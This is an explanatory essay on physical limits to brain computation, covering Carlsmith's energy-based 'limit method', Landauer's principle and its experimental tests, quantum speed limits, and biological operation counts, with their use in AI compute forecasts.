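# Physical upper bounds on brain computation from energy use and the thermodynamics of information

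## The question and the argument in outline

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at body temperature is about 3×10^-21 joules. Dividing the brain's power by this energy gives the largest number of bits it could erase per second, about 7×10^21. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use this erasure ceiling to bound the computing power a machine would need to match the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, named this approach the limit method. It is difficult to convert erased bits into arithmetic operations and to define "matching the brain".

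### Who wanted the number

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It made grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, so it wanted to forecast when AI systems would be able to do what people can do. Such forecasts are known as AI timelines. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested some arguments for estimating computing requirements from facts about the brain. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, took up these arguments, consulted more than 30 experts and expanded the project considerably.

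Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had already tried to predict when computer hardware would become "equivalent" to a brain. Such hardware would still need the right software, which might be very hard to write. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), explained why the hardware estimate still mattered. In machine learning, training produces the software, and training a system means running it an enormous number of times. The image classifier ResNet-152, for example, takes about 10^10 arithmetic steps to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train. An estimate of the computation needed to run a brain-like system is therefore a starting point for estimating the computation needed to create one, and Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures in that way.

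The limit method is older than the report. *The thermodynamic cost of fast thought* (De Castro, 2012) applied the same physics to fast, automatic thinking. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, about a trillion times what the brain uses, and that thinking machines were therefore a long way off. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) instead used the brain's energy use to limit how much it can compute. Sandberg's limit was 1.6×10^22 irreversible operations, which erase information, per second. That is about twice the erasure ceiling, because he put the energy needed to erase a bit at 1.3×10^-21 joules, less than half the correct value. Carlsmith gives the limit as 10^23 operations per second, which is looser than necessary because that many erasures would take about 300 watts, far more than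 the brain uses.

### The quantity being bounded

The limit method is supposed to bound a number of floating point operations per second. A computer stores a floating point number in a form like scientific notation, as some significant digits and an exponent. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two such numbers is one floating point operation, or FLOP. For example, multiplying 3.2×10^5 by 2×10^-3 to get 6.4×10^2 is one FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does each second. EfficientNet-B2, a compact image-recognition network, takes about 10^9 FLOP to label one picture. People can recognise roughly ten images a second, and running the network at that pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. When Carlsmith was writing, a V100, a graphics chip costing about $10,000, could do about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost around a billion dollars, could do about 4×10^17.

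Carlsmith tries to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer, with the right software, to do any cognitive task the human brain can do. A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, and taking up to a week to review a *Nature* submission as well as an average referee would. He leaves aside whether the computer would be conscious or matter morally. If a task also needs a body, he counts only the brain's contribution. He also ignores differences between people's brains, which are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

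The definition assumes that the computer has adequate, though not fantastic, amounts of everything else it needs, such as memory and the capacity to move data around. A real machine could reach the FLOP/s figure and still fail at the tasks because it lacks these resources. For example, Eugene Izhikevich had to regenerate the anatomy of his large brain simulation at every time step because he did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its connections.

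An amount of computation that is enough for the brain's tasks may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when there is only one other bridge to study. If that bridge is made of brick, one can count its bricks and conclude that 100,000 are enough. But a cleverer design might have used half as many, and the count doesn't show how many could be saved. The brain is likewise one example of a system that does these tasks, so an upper bound on its computation would show only that the minimum is at or below that bound.

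People often talk about the number of operations the brain performs. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the brain's computational power as the number of operations a typical adult brain performs per unit of time. That number is not the target here, because "operation" has no fixed meaning until someone picks a level of description. Protein channels in the brain's cells open and close far more often than signals pass between the cells, and either event could count as an operation.

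The choice matters even for machines that people understand completely. A V100 has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked and counted one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate 2×10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what it delivers. A similar mismatch arises when a person multiplies two 32-bit numbers in their head, which takes a great deal of neural activity but which a computer can do with a single FLOP. Asking how much computation is enough for the tasks avoids having to decide which count is the true one.

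### Neurons, and four ways to an estimate

The brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that send and receive electrical and chemical signals. A neuron receives signals mostly through its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon to synapses, the junctions with other cells. There the spike can release chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. The typical size of that push is the synapse's weight, which changes with experience and is one way the brain learns. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Cells also signal in other ways, such as through chemicals that spread more widely through the tissue, and neuroscientists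 disagree about how much these matter for computation.

Carlsmith groups the ways of estimating the brain's FLOP/s from these facts into four methods. The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells and synapses closely enough to reproduce what it can do, for example by counting one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse. The functional method takes an artificial system that does the job of some part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales up the computation it uses to the whole brain. The communication method, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, uses the rate at which the brain moves information as evidence of how much it computes, on the reasoning that a well-designed system would not have far more of one capacity than it could use with the other. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics.

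### The four premises

The limit method's argument has four premises:

1. The brain uses at most about 20 watts.
2. Erasing one bit at body temperature costs at least kT ln 2 of energy, the Landauer minimum, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. The brain therefore erases at most about 7×10^21 bits per second.
3. Each useful elementary operation in the brain, on average, erases at least one bit or dissipates at least that much energy, turning it into heat that can do no further work.
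4. One FLOP, on average, is enough to replace one such operation.

So about 7×10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

Multiplying Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) by body temperature (310 kelvin) and the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) gives 2.97×10^-21 joules. Dividing the brain's 20 joules a second by this gives 6.7×10^21 erasures a second. By premise 3, the brain cannot carry out more useful operations than this, and by premise 4, a computer can replace each of them with one FLOP.

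Premise 1 comes from physiology and premise 2 from physics. Most estimates of the brain's power use that Carlsmith found lie between 10 and 20 watts. Using 20 watts makes the upper bound less likely to be too low, and using 10 would only halve it. Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, the source of the figure in premise 2, though some have criticized it.

These two premises set an upper limit on erasures, which is the number a perfectly efficient device could perform on the same energy. If the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, spends a million times the Landauer minimum on each operation, it performs a millionth of that number. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) applies the same principle to the cortex and concludes that it "may perform" over 1.2×10^21 logical operations per second. This figure is also an upper limit, though it is easily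 mistaken for an estimate of what the cortex does.

The other two premises need separate arguments because thermodynamics doesn't define a useful operation or a FLOP. Premise 3 could fail if the brain relied on logically reversible steps, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. Such steps erase nothing, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for them, and on suitable hardware they could in theory use almost no energy. Premise 4 could fail if some physical process in the brain used little energy to do what takes a digital computer a long series of multiplications. Carlsmith lists complex chemical interactions and continuous changes over time as possible examples.

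The two premises can also make up for each other's failures. Let b be the average energy that a useful operation dissipates, in units of kT ln 2, and let f be the average number of FLOP needed to replace it. The brain can then afford at most 7×10^21 / b operations per second, and replacing all of them takes at most

7×10^21 × f / b FLOP/s.

Premise 3 guarantees that b is at least 1, and premise 4 that f is at most 1, but the conclusion holds whenever f is no larger than b. If replacing an operation took 1,000 FLOP but the operation dissipated a million times the Landauer minimum, premise 4 would be false, yet the requirement would still be only 7×10^18 FLOP/s. The conclusion is at risk if an operation takes many FLOP to replace and dissipates very little energy. An operation that took ten FLOP to replace and dissipated a hundredth of the minimum would raise the requirement a thousandfold,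 from 7×10^21 to 7×10^24 FLOP/s.

The "or" in premise 3 covers two routes to the conclusion. The first is to argue that any process resembling the brain's information processing must discard bits, then use Landauer's principle to convert bits into joules. The second is to argue directly from the brain's hardware that its operations dissipate more than kT ln 2, whether or not they erase anything. Carlsmith finds the second route stronger, but he finds it awkward that this route doesn't use Landauer's principle, which makes kT ln 2 just one convenient unit of energy among many.

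### Why start from energy

The method is useful because its physical part does not depend on any theory of how neurons compute, and nobody has a complete theory. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no one had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor. Even with perfect access to every part of it, they could not recover a meaningful account of how the chip processed information.

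Because of this ignorance, many mechanistic estimates could be wrong for the same reason. Most published ones multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate and assign some amount of computation to each spike that arrives. If that approach is wrong, all of these estimates are wrong, and their rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates also depend heavily on how much biological detail is simulated. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave figures from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s for different levels of detail.

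The energy limit applies however these disagreements are resolved. Even if dendrites, or proteins inside each cell, compute far more than the textbook account allows, they still draw on the same 20 watts, so premises 1 and 2 cap their erasures along with all others in the brain. Carlsmith writes in his summary that the arguments for the rest of the method appeal to considerations that apply "even if more specific assumptions from other methods are mistaken". This is a weaker kind of independence than that of premises 1 and 2. The case for premise 3 rests on general facts about the brain, such as its warmth, its noise and the size of its working parts, and the case for premise 4 rests on a judgement about how much one low-energy physical event could accomplish. Someone could reject every current model of the neuron and still accept both, but they would be accepting claims about how the brain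 works. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than about 7×10^21 FLOP/s, but he does not regard the figure as a clean physical limit.

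## Quantum limits on computing speed

The limit method starts from the energy needed to erase information. Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit on how fast any physical system, including a brain or a computer, can change from one state to another. This limit depends on how much energy the system contains. An argument based on it would need no premise about erasure, but the limit is far higher than any serious estimate of the computation needed to match the brain.

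### Bremermann's limit

In *Optimization through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), Bremermann conjectured that no data processing system, "whether artificial or living", can process more than 2×10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He counted a bit as processed when it passed through a channel inside the system, such as the link between a computer's memory and its arithmetic unit.

A machine has to represent information physically, and Bremermann assumed that it does so with energy levels. By E = mc², where m is mass and c is the speed of light, a gram of matter has about 9×10^13 joules available for this. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6×10^-34 joule-seconds. Finer distinctions between levels therefore take longer to read, and the machine can read at most mc²/h bits per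 second. For one gram, this is 1.4×10^47, which he rounded up.

Bremermann wanted to show that faster computers would never solve some problems by trying every possibility. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits, but chess has about 10^120 possible move sequences. His limit for a 1.4-kilogram brain is about 3×10^50 bits per second.

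Bremermann called the result a conjecture because he knew the argument was incomplete. Its weakest part is the use of the uncertainty principle, since Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown in 1961 that a precise measurement of energy need not take a long time. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, describes the validity of his treatment as "largely disputed". Physicists later derived a similar limit without relying on how long a measurement takes.

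### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Two states of a quantum system can overlap, in which case no measurement can reliably tell which of them the system is in. Physicists call states with no overlap orthogonal. The 0 and 1 of a working memory cell are orthogonal, for example, so flipping the bit means moving the system from one state to an orthogonal one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that this takes a time of at least πħ/2E. A system can therefore make at most

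2E/πħ

such changes per second. Here E is the system's average energy above its ground state, the lowest energy it can have, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, h/2π, or 1.05×10^-34 joule-seconds.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies, and a measurement would find the energy E_n with some probability p_n. Each part of the combination oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, the overlap between the system's state and its starting state is

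S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ).

The new state is orthogonal to the old one when S is zero. Margolus and Levitin used the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero upwards, to show that

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S,

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. When S is zero both parts are zero, so 2Et/πħ must be at least 1, which gives the minimum time.

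A system in an equal superposition of its ground state and a state of energy 2E reaches this limit, alternating between two orthogonal states at the maximum rate. A system that passes through a long series of different states, as a computer does, can change at most half as fast, at a rate of E/πħ. An older theorem, by Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm, used the spread in a system's energy instead of the average. On its own, that theorem would allow a system with little average energy to change arbitrarily fast, because the spread can be very large even when the average is small.

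Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, treat a move to an orthogonal state as one elementary step of a computation, since a measurement can distinguish only orthogonal states with certainty. But a computer need not work in such steps. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum system that runs a program of any length while passing through only about three orthogonal states. A broad wave carries the computation forward, so the system's states at successive steps overlap heavily. The whole program takes roughly as long as flipping a single bit would at the same energy. Jordan concluded that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that deriving a limit requires further assumptions, such as how densely a machine can pack its information. The theorem still limits how many distinguishable changes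 a system can make, and spikes and chemical signals in the brain are such changes.

### A kilogram of matter and 20 joules

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied the theorem to an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that puts all the energy of its matter into computing. One kilogram is equivalent to 9.0×10^16 joules, so the limit of 2E/πħ is 5.4×10^50 operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors would not raise the total, because a logic gate with a thousandth of the energy runs at a thousandth of the speed. Lloyd didn't expect anyone to build such a machine. A real laptop has nearly all its energy in the form of its particles' mass and uses billions of electrons to store one bit.

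The same sum for 20 joules, the energy the brain uses in one second, is

2 × 20 / (3.14 × 1.05×10^-34) ≈ 1.2×10^35 operations per second,

or half that for a long series of different states.

The choice of 20 joules is arbitrary, because the theorem concerns the energy a system contains and the brain's 20 watts is a rate of flow. An isolated system with 20 joules above its ground state could keep changing at the theorem's maximum rate indefinitely without giving off any heat. It could make 10^36 changes in ten seconds with the same 20 joules, whereas a device that used 20 watts to erase bits would turn 200 joules into heat in that time. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* also states that the energy that sets the rate of change is not, in general, energy that the system dissipates. Speed is therefore limited by stored energy, and power limits how much heat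 a system can keep producing. Using 20 joules in the formula assumes that energy stays in the brain for one second before leaving. If it stayed for a minute, the limit would be 60 times higher, and if the brain's whole mass counted, as in Lloyd's laptop, the limit would be about 8×10^50.

Even the lowest of these figures is about 18 trillion times the erasure ceiling. It is also 10^18 times the top of the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy finds plausible on the mechanistic method. The gap exists because the brain's parts are slow. A component with only the Landauer minimum of energy could in principle change state 1.8×10^13 times a second, whereas a neuron's spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that biological information processing runs much more slowly than the quantum limit,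 though quantum computers reach that limit if one counts only the energy that drives their logic gates.

### Counting operations in living matter

Two papers from 2025 nevertheless used the physics of computation to count the operations that living things perform. They count particular physical events in cells, so their results are much lower than the limits above. It is hard to decide whether a computer would have to reproduce those events.

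In *Natural Intelligence*, Lloyd and Reilly (2025) define a biological operation, or "bio-op", as an elementary molecular change with a biologically active function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. For the brain, they count the release or binding of neurotransmitters, the molecules that carry a signal across a synapse. They assume 10^11 neurons that each fire ten times a second, with 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 molecules released at each synapse per spike, which gives 10^19 bio-ops per second. Ten spikes a second is probably too many, and Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 would give 10^17 to 10^18 bio-ops per second.

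A computer would not need to reproduce most of these events separately. The 10,000 molecules influence the receiving neuron mainly through their total effect on its voltage, and if one addition can represent that effect, one FLOP replaces 10,000 bio-ops. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse for more complicated effects and up to another 100 for learning, which is still far fewer than the number of molecules. Lloyd and Reilly also give counts for other definitions of an operation, and the choice of definition changes the answer by a factor of more than a million. They put the brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second if an operation is the firing of a neuron or synapse, and at a few trillion per second if only the information in trains of spikes counts.

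They also estimate that the whole body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, about as many as the logical operations performed by all the world's computers. They assume that 1 to 10 percent of the body's 100 watts goes into bio-ops, at 0.1 to 1 electron volts each (an electron volt is 1.6×10^-19 joules). But those assumptions give 6×10^18 to 6×10^20 per second, and the published range fits only if all 100 watts go into bio-ops. In either case, much of the total is chemistry that keeps cells alive, which a computer doing the brain's cognitive work would not need.

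Many of the protein fibres that give cells their structure contain networks of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs and emits ultraviolet light. In these networks, many tryptophan molecules can share the energy of one photon and emit it faster than a single molecule would, an effect called superradiance. From the speed of this emission, Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, estimates that a bundle of fibres in an axon can perform up to 10^13 operations per second. The Margolus–Levitin limit for an ultraviolet photon's energy is about 10^15 operations per second. Counting only spikes as operations, as is usual, gives a neuron about 1,000 per second.

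Kurian extends the estimate to all complex cells on Earth and gets about 10^41 operations per second, or up to 10^60 over the planet's history. That total is roughly the square root of the 10^120 operations that Lloyd calculated for the observable universe in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), and Kurian conjectures that this is not a coincidence. Lloyd and Reilly tried to verify these results but got 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second for all life, and 10^50 to 10^52 over its history. They attribute the 10^60 to an assumption that all the mass-energy of living things goes into computing. Kurian's calculation instead multiplies the rate for each fibre by the number of fibres, so the estimates differ mostly because they count different things.

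For a brain with one such bundle in each of its 10^11 neurons, Kurian's rate comes to 10^24 operations per second. The brain could not sustain this rate, because Kurian calculates that removing the errors would take up to 10^5 watts, about 5,000 times the brain's power consumption. He calls this sustainable because it would use only 0.1 percent of the brain's mass-energy in 30 years, but the brain gets its energy from food and cannot convert its own mass into energy.

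There is also little evidence that these operations affect thought. The experiment behind the estimate, described in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, measured how efficiently the protein structures emit light, but did not test whether the emission affects when a neuron fires or what signals the neuron sends to other cells. The paper describes the implications of large tryptophan networks for controlling biological systems as "largely unexplored". *What is quantum biology?* treats it as an open question whether relevant quantum effects occur in biology over distances much greater than a few nanometres. A computer would have to reproduce the effect of superradiance only if superradiance influenced the signals that neurons send, and even then it might not need to reproduce every emission.

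### From speed to heat

In the same paper, Bremermann recognized that heat would limit real computers long before quantum mechanics did. He estimated that, at room temperature, observing one bit dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy for signal frequencies below a few trillion cycles per second. The computers of 1962 ran at a billion cycles per second or less, well within that range. Heat is also the earlier limit for neurons, which seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second.

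In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008, most people seemed to expect that an adequate simulation would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. A limit of 10^35 is too high to exclude anything in that range. It is below the 10^43 that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules, but few people think that much detail is necessary. The erasure ceiling of 7×10^21, which is based on heat, is more useful because it lies inside the range and so can count against estimates that people hold.

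## Landauer's principle: the least energy needed to erase a bit

Physicists now apply the minimum energy of kT ln 2 to erasing a bit, whereas Bremermann applied it to observing one. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer of any design must release at least this much heat for each bit it erases. Premise 2 rests on this principle, which follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Under that law, the total entropy of a device and its surroundings cannot fall on average.

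### From entropy to heat

Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. If there are W equally likely states, the entropy is k ln W. *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited* (Sagawa, 2013) illustrates the principle with a simple memory cell, a box with a partition down the middle and one gas molecule inside. The cell stores 0 when the molecule is on the left and 1 when it is on the right.

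Erasing the bit means getting the molecule to the left by a single procedure that works whichever side it started on. Someone who knew that the molecule was on the right could just turn the box around, but doing the same to a molecule on the left would put it on the wrong side. The minimum cost follows in four steps:

1. Before the erasure, the molecule is equally likely to be on either side, which contributes k ln 2 to the cell's entropy.
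2. Afterwards the molecule is certainly on the left, which contributes k ln 1, or zero. The cell's entropy has fallen by k ln 2.
3. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. Q/T is therefore at least k ln 2, and Q is at least kT ln 2.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is 2.97×10^-21 joules. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it is 2.87×10^-21 joules.

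A slow enough erasure reaches the minimum. An operator removes the partition and then pushes the right-hand wall inwards until the molecule has only the left half of the box. A gas of one molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume takes work of

∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

where the integral runs from half the box to the whole box. The gas stays at the same temperature and so keeps the same energy, which means that all of this work leaves as heat.

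In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel describes the principle as little more than the definition of temperature. Temperature determines how much energy it takes to move a unit of entropy into the surroundings.

A device could delay using this energy by keeping the entropy inside itself. In a brain or a computer, the random motion of molecules that store no data can absorb some entropy, but only a finite amount, and a device that runs continuously keeps producing more. The brain would reach this limit quickly. Warming a kilogram of brain tissue by one degree takes about 3,600 joules, so a 1.4-kilogram brain that kept all its 20 watts of heat would warm by a degree about every four minutes. It therefore has to pass its entropy to the blood and skull, so the formula should use their temperature, even when the outside air is colder. A cold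 reservoir inside the brain would reduce the energy needed for erasure for a while, but Riedel points out that the brain has no such reservoir and would soon use one up if it did.

### The generalized bound

Landauer's figure applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, give a more general rule. If all the device's states have the same energy, the least work needed to change the probabilities of those states is

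kT × (S_before − S_after),

where S is the Shannon entropy, −Σ p ln p, added up over the states. This generalized Landauer bound covers any computation, including one with random errors. For an even bit that ends up certainly at 0, S falls from ln 2 to zero and the cost is kT ln 2 again.

A bit that is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1 has less entropy to lose. Its Shannon entropy is

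−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325,

which is 0.47 bits after dividing by ln 2. At 310 kelvin, kT is 4.28×10^-21 joules, so resetting this bit costs at least 1.4×10^-21 joules, a little under half the usual minimum.

The philosopher of physics John Norton is a leading critic of the principle. Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, describes a procedure that would reach this lower figure if it were allowed. The operator first slides the partition slowly to the right until 90 percent of the box is on its left, then removes it and compresses the gas into the left half as before. Overall, a molecule that began on the left releases 0.105 kT of heat, and one that began on the right releases 2.303 kT. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.325 kT.

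The erasure ceiling therefore limits how many bits of uncertainty a device can erase per second, and the number of memory cells it resets can be higher. On 20 watts, a perfectly efficient device could reset 1.4×10^22 of these biased cells per second, twice the ceiling, but together they would hold only 6.7×10^21 bits. Correlations have a similar effect. Two cells that always have the same value hold one bit between them, and a procedure that uses this fact can reset both with kT ln 2 of energy.

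Erasing an asymmetric bit can also seem to take less work than the minimum. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which such an erasure took less than kT ln 2 of work. If the side for 0 is wider than the side for 1, a molecule reset to 0 has more room to move, and this extra entropy offsets part of the entropy that erasure removes. Sagawa's version of the bound includes a term for this. The reduction in work is temporary because the device must squeeze the molecule back into the narrow side whenever it next writes a 1.

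### Logical and thermodynamic reversibility

NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is logically reversible because its input can always be determined from its output. Erasure is not logically reversible, and neither is AND, which gives 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs. A process is thermodynamically reversible if it doesn't increase the total entropy of the device and its surroundings.

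The physicist David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), calls logical and thermodynamic reversibility "two completely distinct concepts". Logical reversibility concerns what happens to each particular state, and thermodynamic reversibility concerns what happens to a probability distribution over states. Maroney, in *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility*, likewise argues that neither implies the other, so erasure need not waste energy and a NOT operation might.

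The slow erasure of the one-molecule cell is thermodynamically reversible, because the cell loses k ln 2 of entropy and the surroundings gain exactly k ln 2, leaving the total unchanged. As Sagawa explains, an operator could run it backwards. The molecule starts on the left and slowly pushes the wall out, absorbing kT ln 2 of heat and doing the same amount of work. Putting the partition back then traps the molecule on either side with equal probability. This restores the original probabilities and recovers the energy, but not the original data, so the erasure is still logically irreversible.

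A NOT operation loses no information, but an ordinary chip still wastes energy every time it performs one. Ray and Crutchfield (2022), in *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing*, put the energy use of current transistor logic at 1,000 to 10,000 times kT ln 2, and propose circuits that would perform logically reversible operations using far less.

The total energy a computation uses is the Landauer minimum plus whatever the hardware wastes. A device could in principle recover the Landauer part, but only by running the expansion described above, which fills blank memory with random data, and storing the work. Unless the brain has some mechanism for doing this, all the heat from its erasures counts toward the 20 watts it uses.

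### Experimental tests

For half a century nobody tested the principle, because 3×10^-21 joules is too little heat to measure directly. Experimenters eventually tested it by trapping a small object whose position represents the bit, tracking its movements, and calculating the work and heat from its path and the forces on it.

A group in Lyon published the first such test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in detail. The group held a silica bead two micrometres wide in water, using a laser that switched 10,000 times a second between two spots about a micrometre apart. The bead could sit in either spot, or "well". At full laser power, the energy barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT, and the bead would typically have stayed in one well for about 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to about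 2.2 kT, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards the well representing 0, and raised the barrier again.

They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting, starting half of the runs in each well. As they slowed the erasures, the average heat fell towards the Landauer minimum and levelled off there. At most about 95 percent of the runs ended in the correct well, because the bead sometimes escaped while the barrier was rising. An erasure that fails one time in 20 leaves some uncertainty, so by the generalized bound its minimum heat is 0.49 kT, compared with 0.69 kT for a perfect erasure.

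Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. A camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide every hundredth of a second, and a computer applied voltages that pushed the particle as two real wells would have. This let them use a barrier of 13 kT, high enough to prevent accidental crossings. They measured the average work for erasures of different durations and extrapolated to an infinitely slow one, which gave 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with the predicted 0.69 kT.

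They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the same barrier without tilting the wells towards one side. The particle then ended up in either well at random, so no information was lost, and the extrapolated work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This is strong evidence that erasure takes work because it reduces two possible states to one, and not because the particle is handled. Some individual erasures took less work than kT ln 2, and a few can draw energy from the water, because the minimum applies only to the average.

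Other groups have used electrical circuits, nanomagnets, trapped ions and molecular magnets as memories. The newest test, *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026), used a tiny cantilever, a springy strip that vibrates about 1,090 times a second in air. An electric force controlled by feedback gives it two stable positions. Erasures that lasted about 100 times the cantilever's settling time used an amount of energy within 1 percent of the Landauer minimum, and faster erasures used more.

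Another experiment at the same laboratory used less than the minimum energy to erase a bit. Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, delayed the feedback so that the force switched direction only after the cantilever had gone slightly past the midpoint. Each delayed switch took energy out of the cantilever and cooled it. Erasing a bit then took 0.54 kT on average, or 78 percent of the minimum.

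This does not violate the second law, because the feedback circuit has to store which side the cantilever came from, and the measured work leaves out the energy needed to erase that record. Dago and Bellon compare the circuit to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that seems to break the second law by observing and sorting molecules. With a long enough delay, the measured work would fall to zero, and the entire kT ln 2 would go into erasing the circuit's record.

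All these experiments count only the work done on the object that holds the bit. In the experiment by Jun and colleagues, the 5-milliwatt laser that lit the particle emitted more than 10^19 times the Landauer minimum in 15 seconds. The experiments show that particular memories can approach the minimum, but they cannot rule out a memory that does better. Confidence that no such memory is possible comes from the second law.

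### The dispute over the proof

John Earman and Norton objected in the 1990s that physicists use Landauer's principle to defend the second law against Maxwell's demon, although the principle is not independent of that law. In *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, Charles Bennett, a pioneer of reversible computing, ranks this among the main objections and calls it the one "of greatest merit". The objection does not affect the limit method, because premise 2 can assume that the second law holds in the brain.

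Norton later objected that the proofs ignore fluctuations, the random jostling of small objects by heat. One proof he criticized, published by James Ladyman and colleagues in 2007, connects a memory to a one-molecule gas. A partition traps the molecule on a random side, and the memory records which side it is on. This record determines which way a piston lets the gas expand, turning kT ln 2 of heat into work. An erasure then resets the memory. Everything is now as it was at the start, so if the erasure took less than kT ln 2 of work on average, repeating the cycle would turn heat into work indefinitely, which the second law forbids.

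The proof assumes that the gas can expand with almost no waste. Norton denies this, because fluctuations can undo any step at the molecular scale. He calculates that if a process creates an amount of entropy ΔS, the odds of finding it complete and not reversed are e^(ΔS/k) to 1. Creating only k ln 2 gives odds of 2 to 1, which are too low for a usable memory. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k, more than four times as much. On this view, real erasures always dissipate well over kT ln 2, and the minimum has little practical meaning.

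Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, replied with a proof that allows for fluctuations of any size and does not assume that reversible processes exist. It concerns average heat, which a patient operator can bring as close to the ideal as they like by working slowly, even if single runs vary wildly. For a symmetric memory, Myrvold's result amounts to

e^(−Q₀/kT) + e^(−Q₁/kT) ≤ 1,

where Q₀ and Q₁ are the average heat released when the bit starts as 0 and as 1. If they are equal, each must be at least kT ln 2. A procedure can make one of them smaller only by making the other larger, as the sliding partition does with 0.105 kT and 2.303 kT.

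Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Myrvold takes the fields that push the particle as given and leaves out their sources, much as the experiments leave out the laser. Norton counts the entropy needed to drive the whole process to completion. Myrvold's proof makes a good case that kT ln 2 is the right minimum for the memory itself, but a complete machine could still need more.

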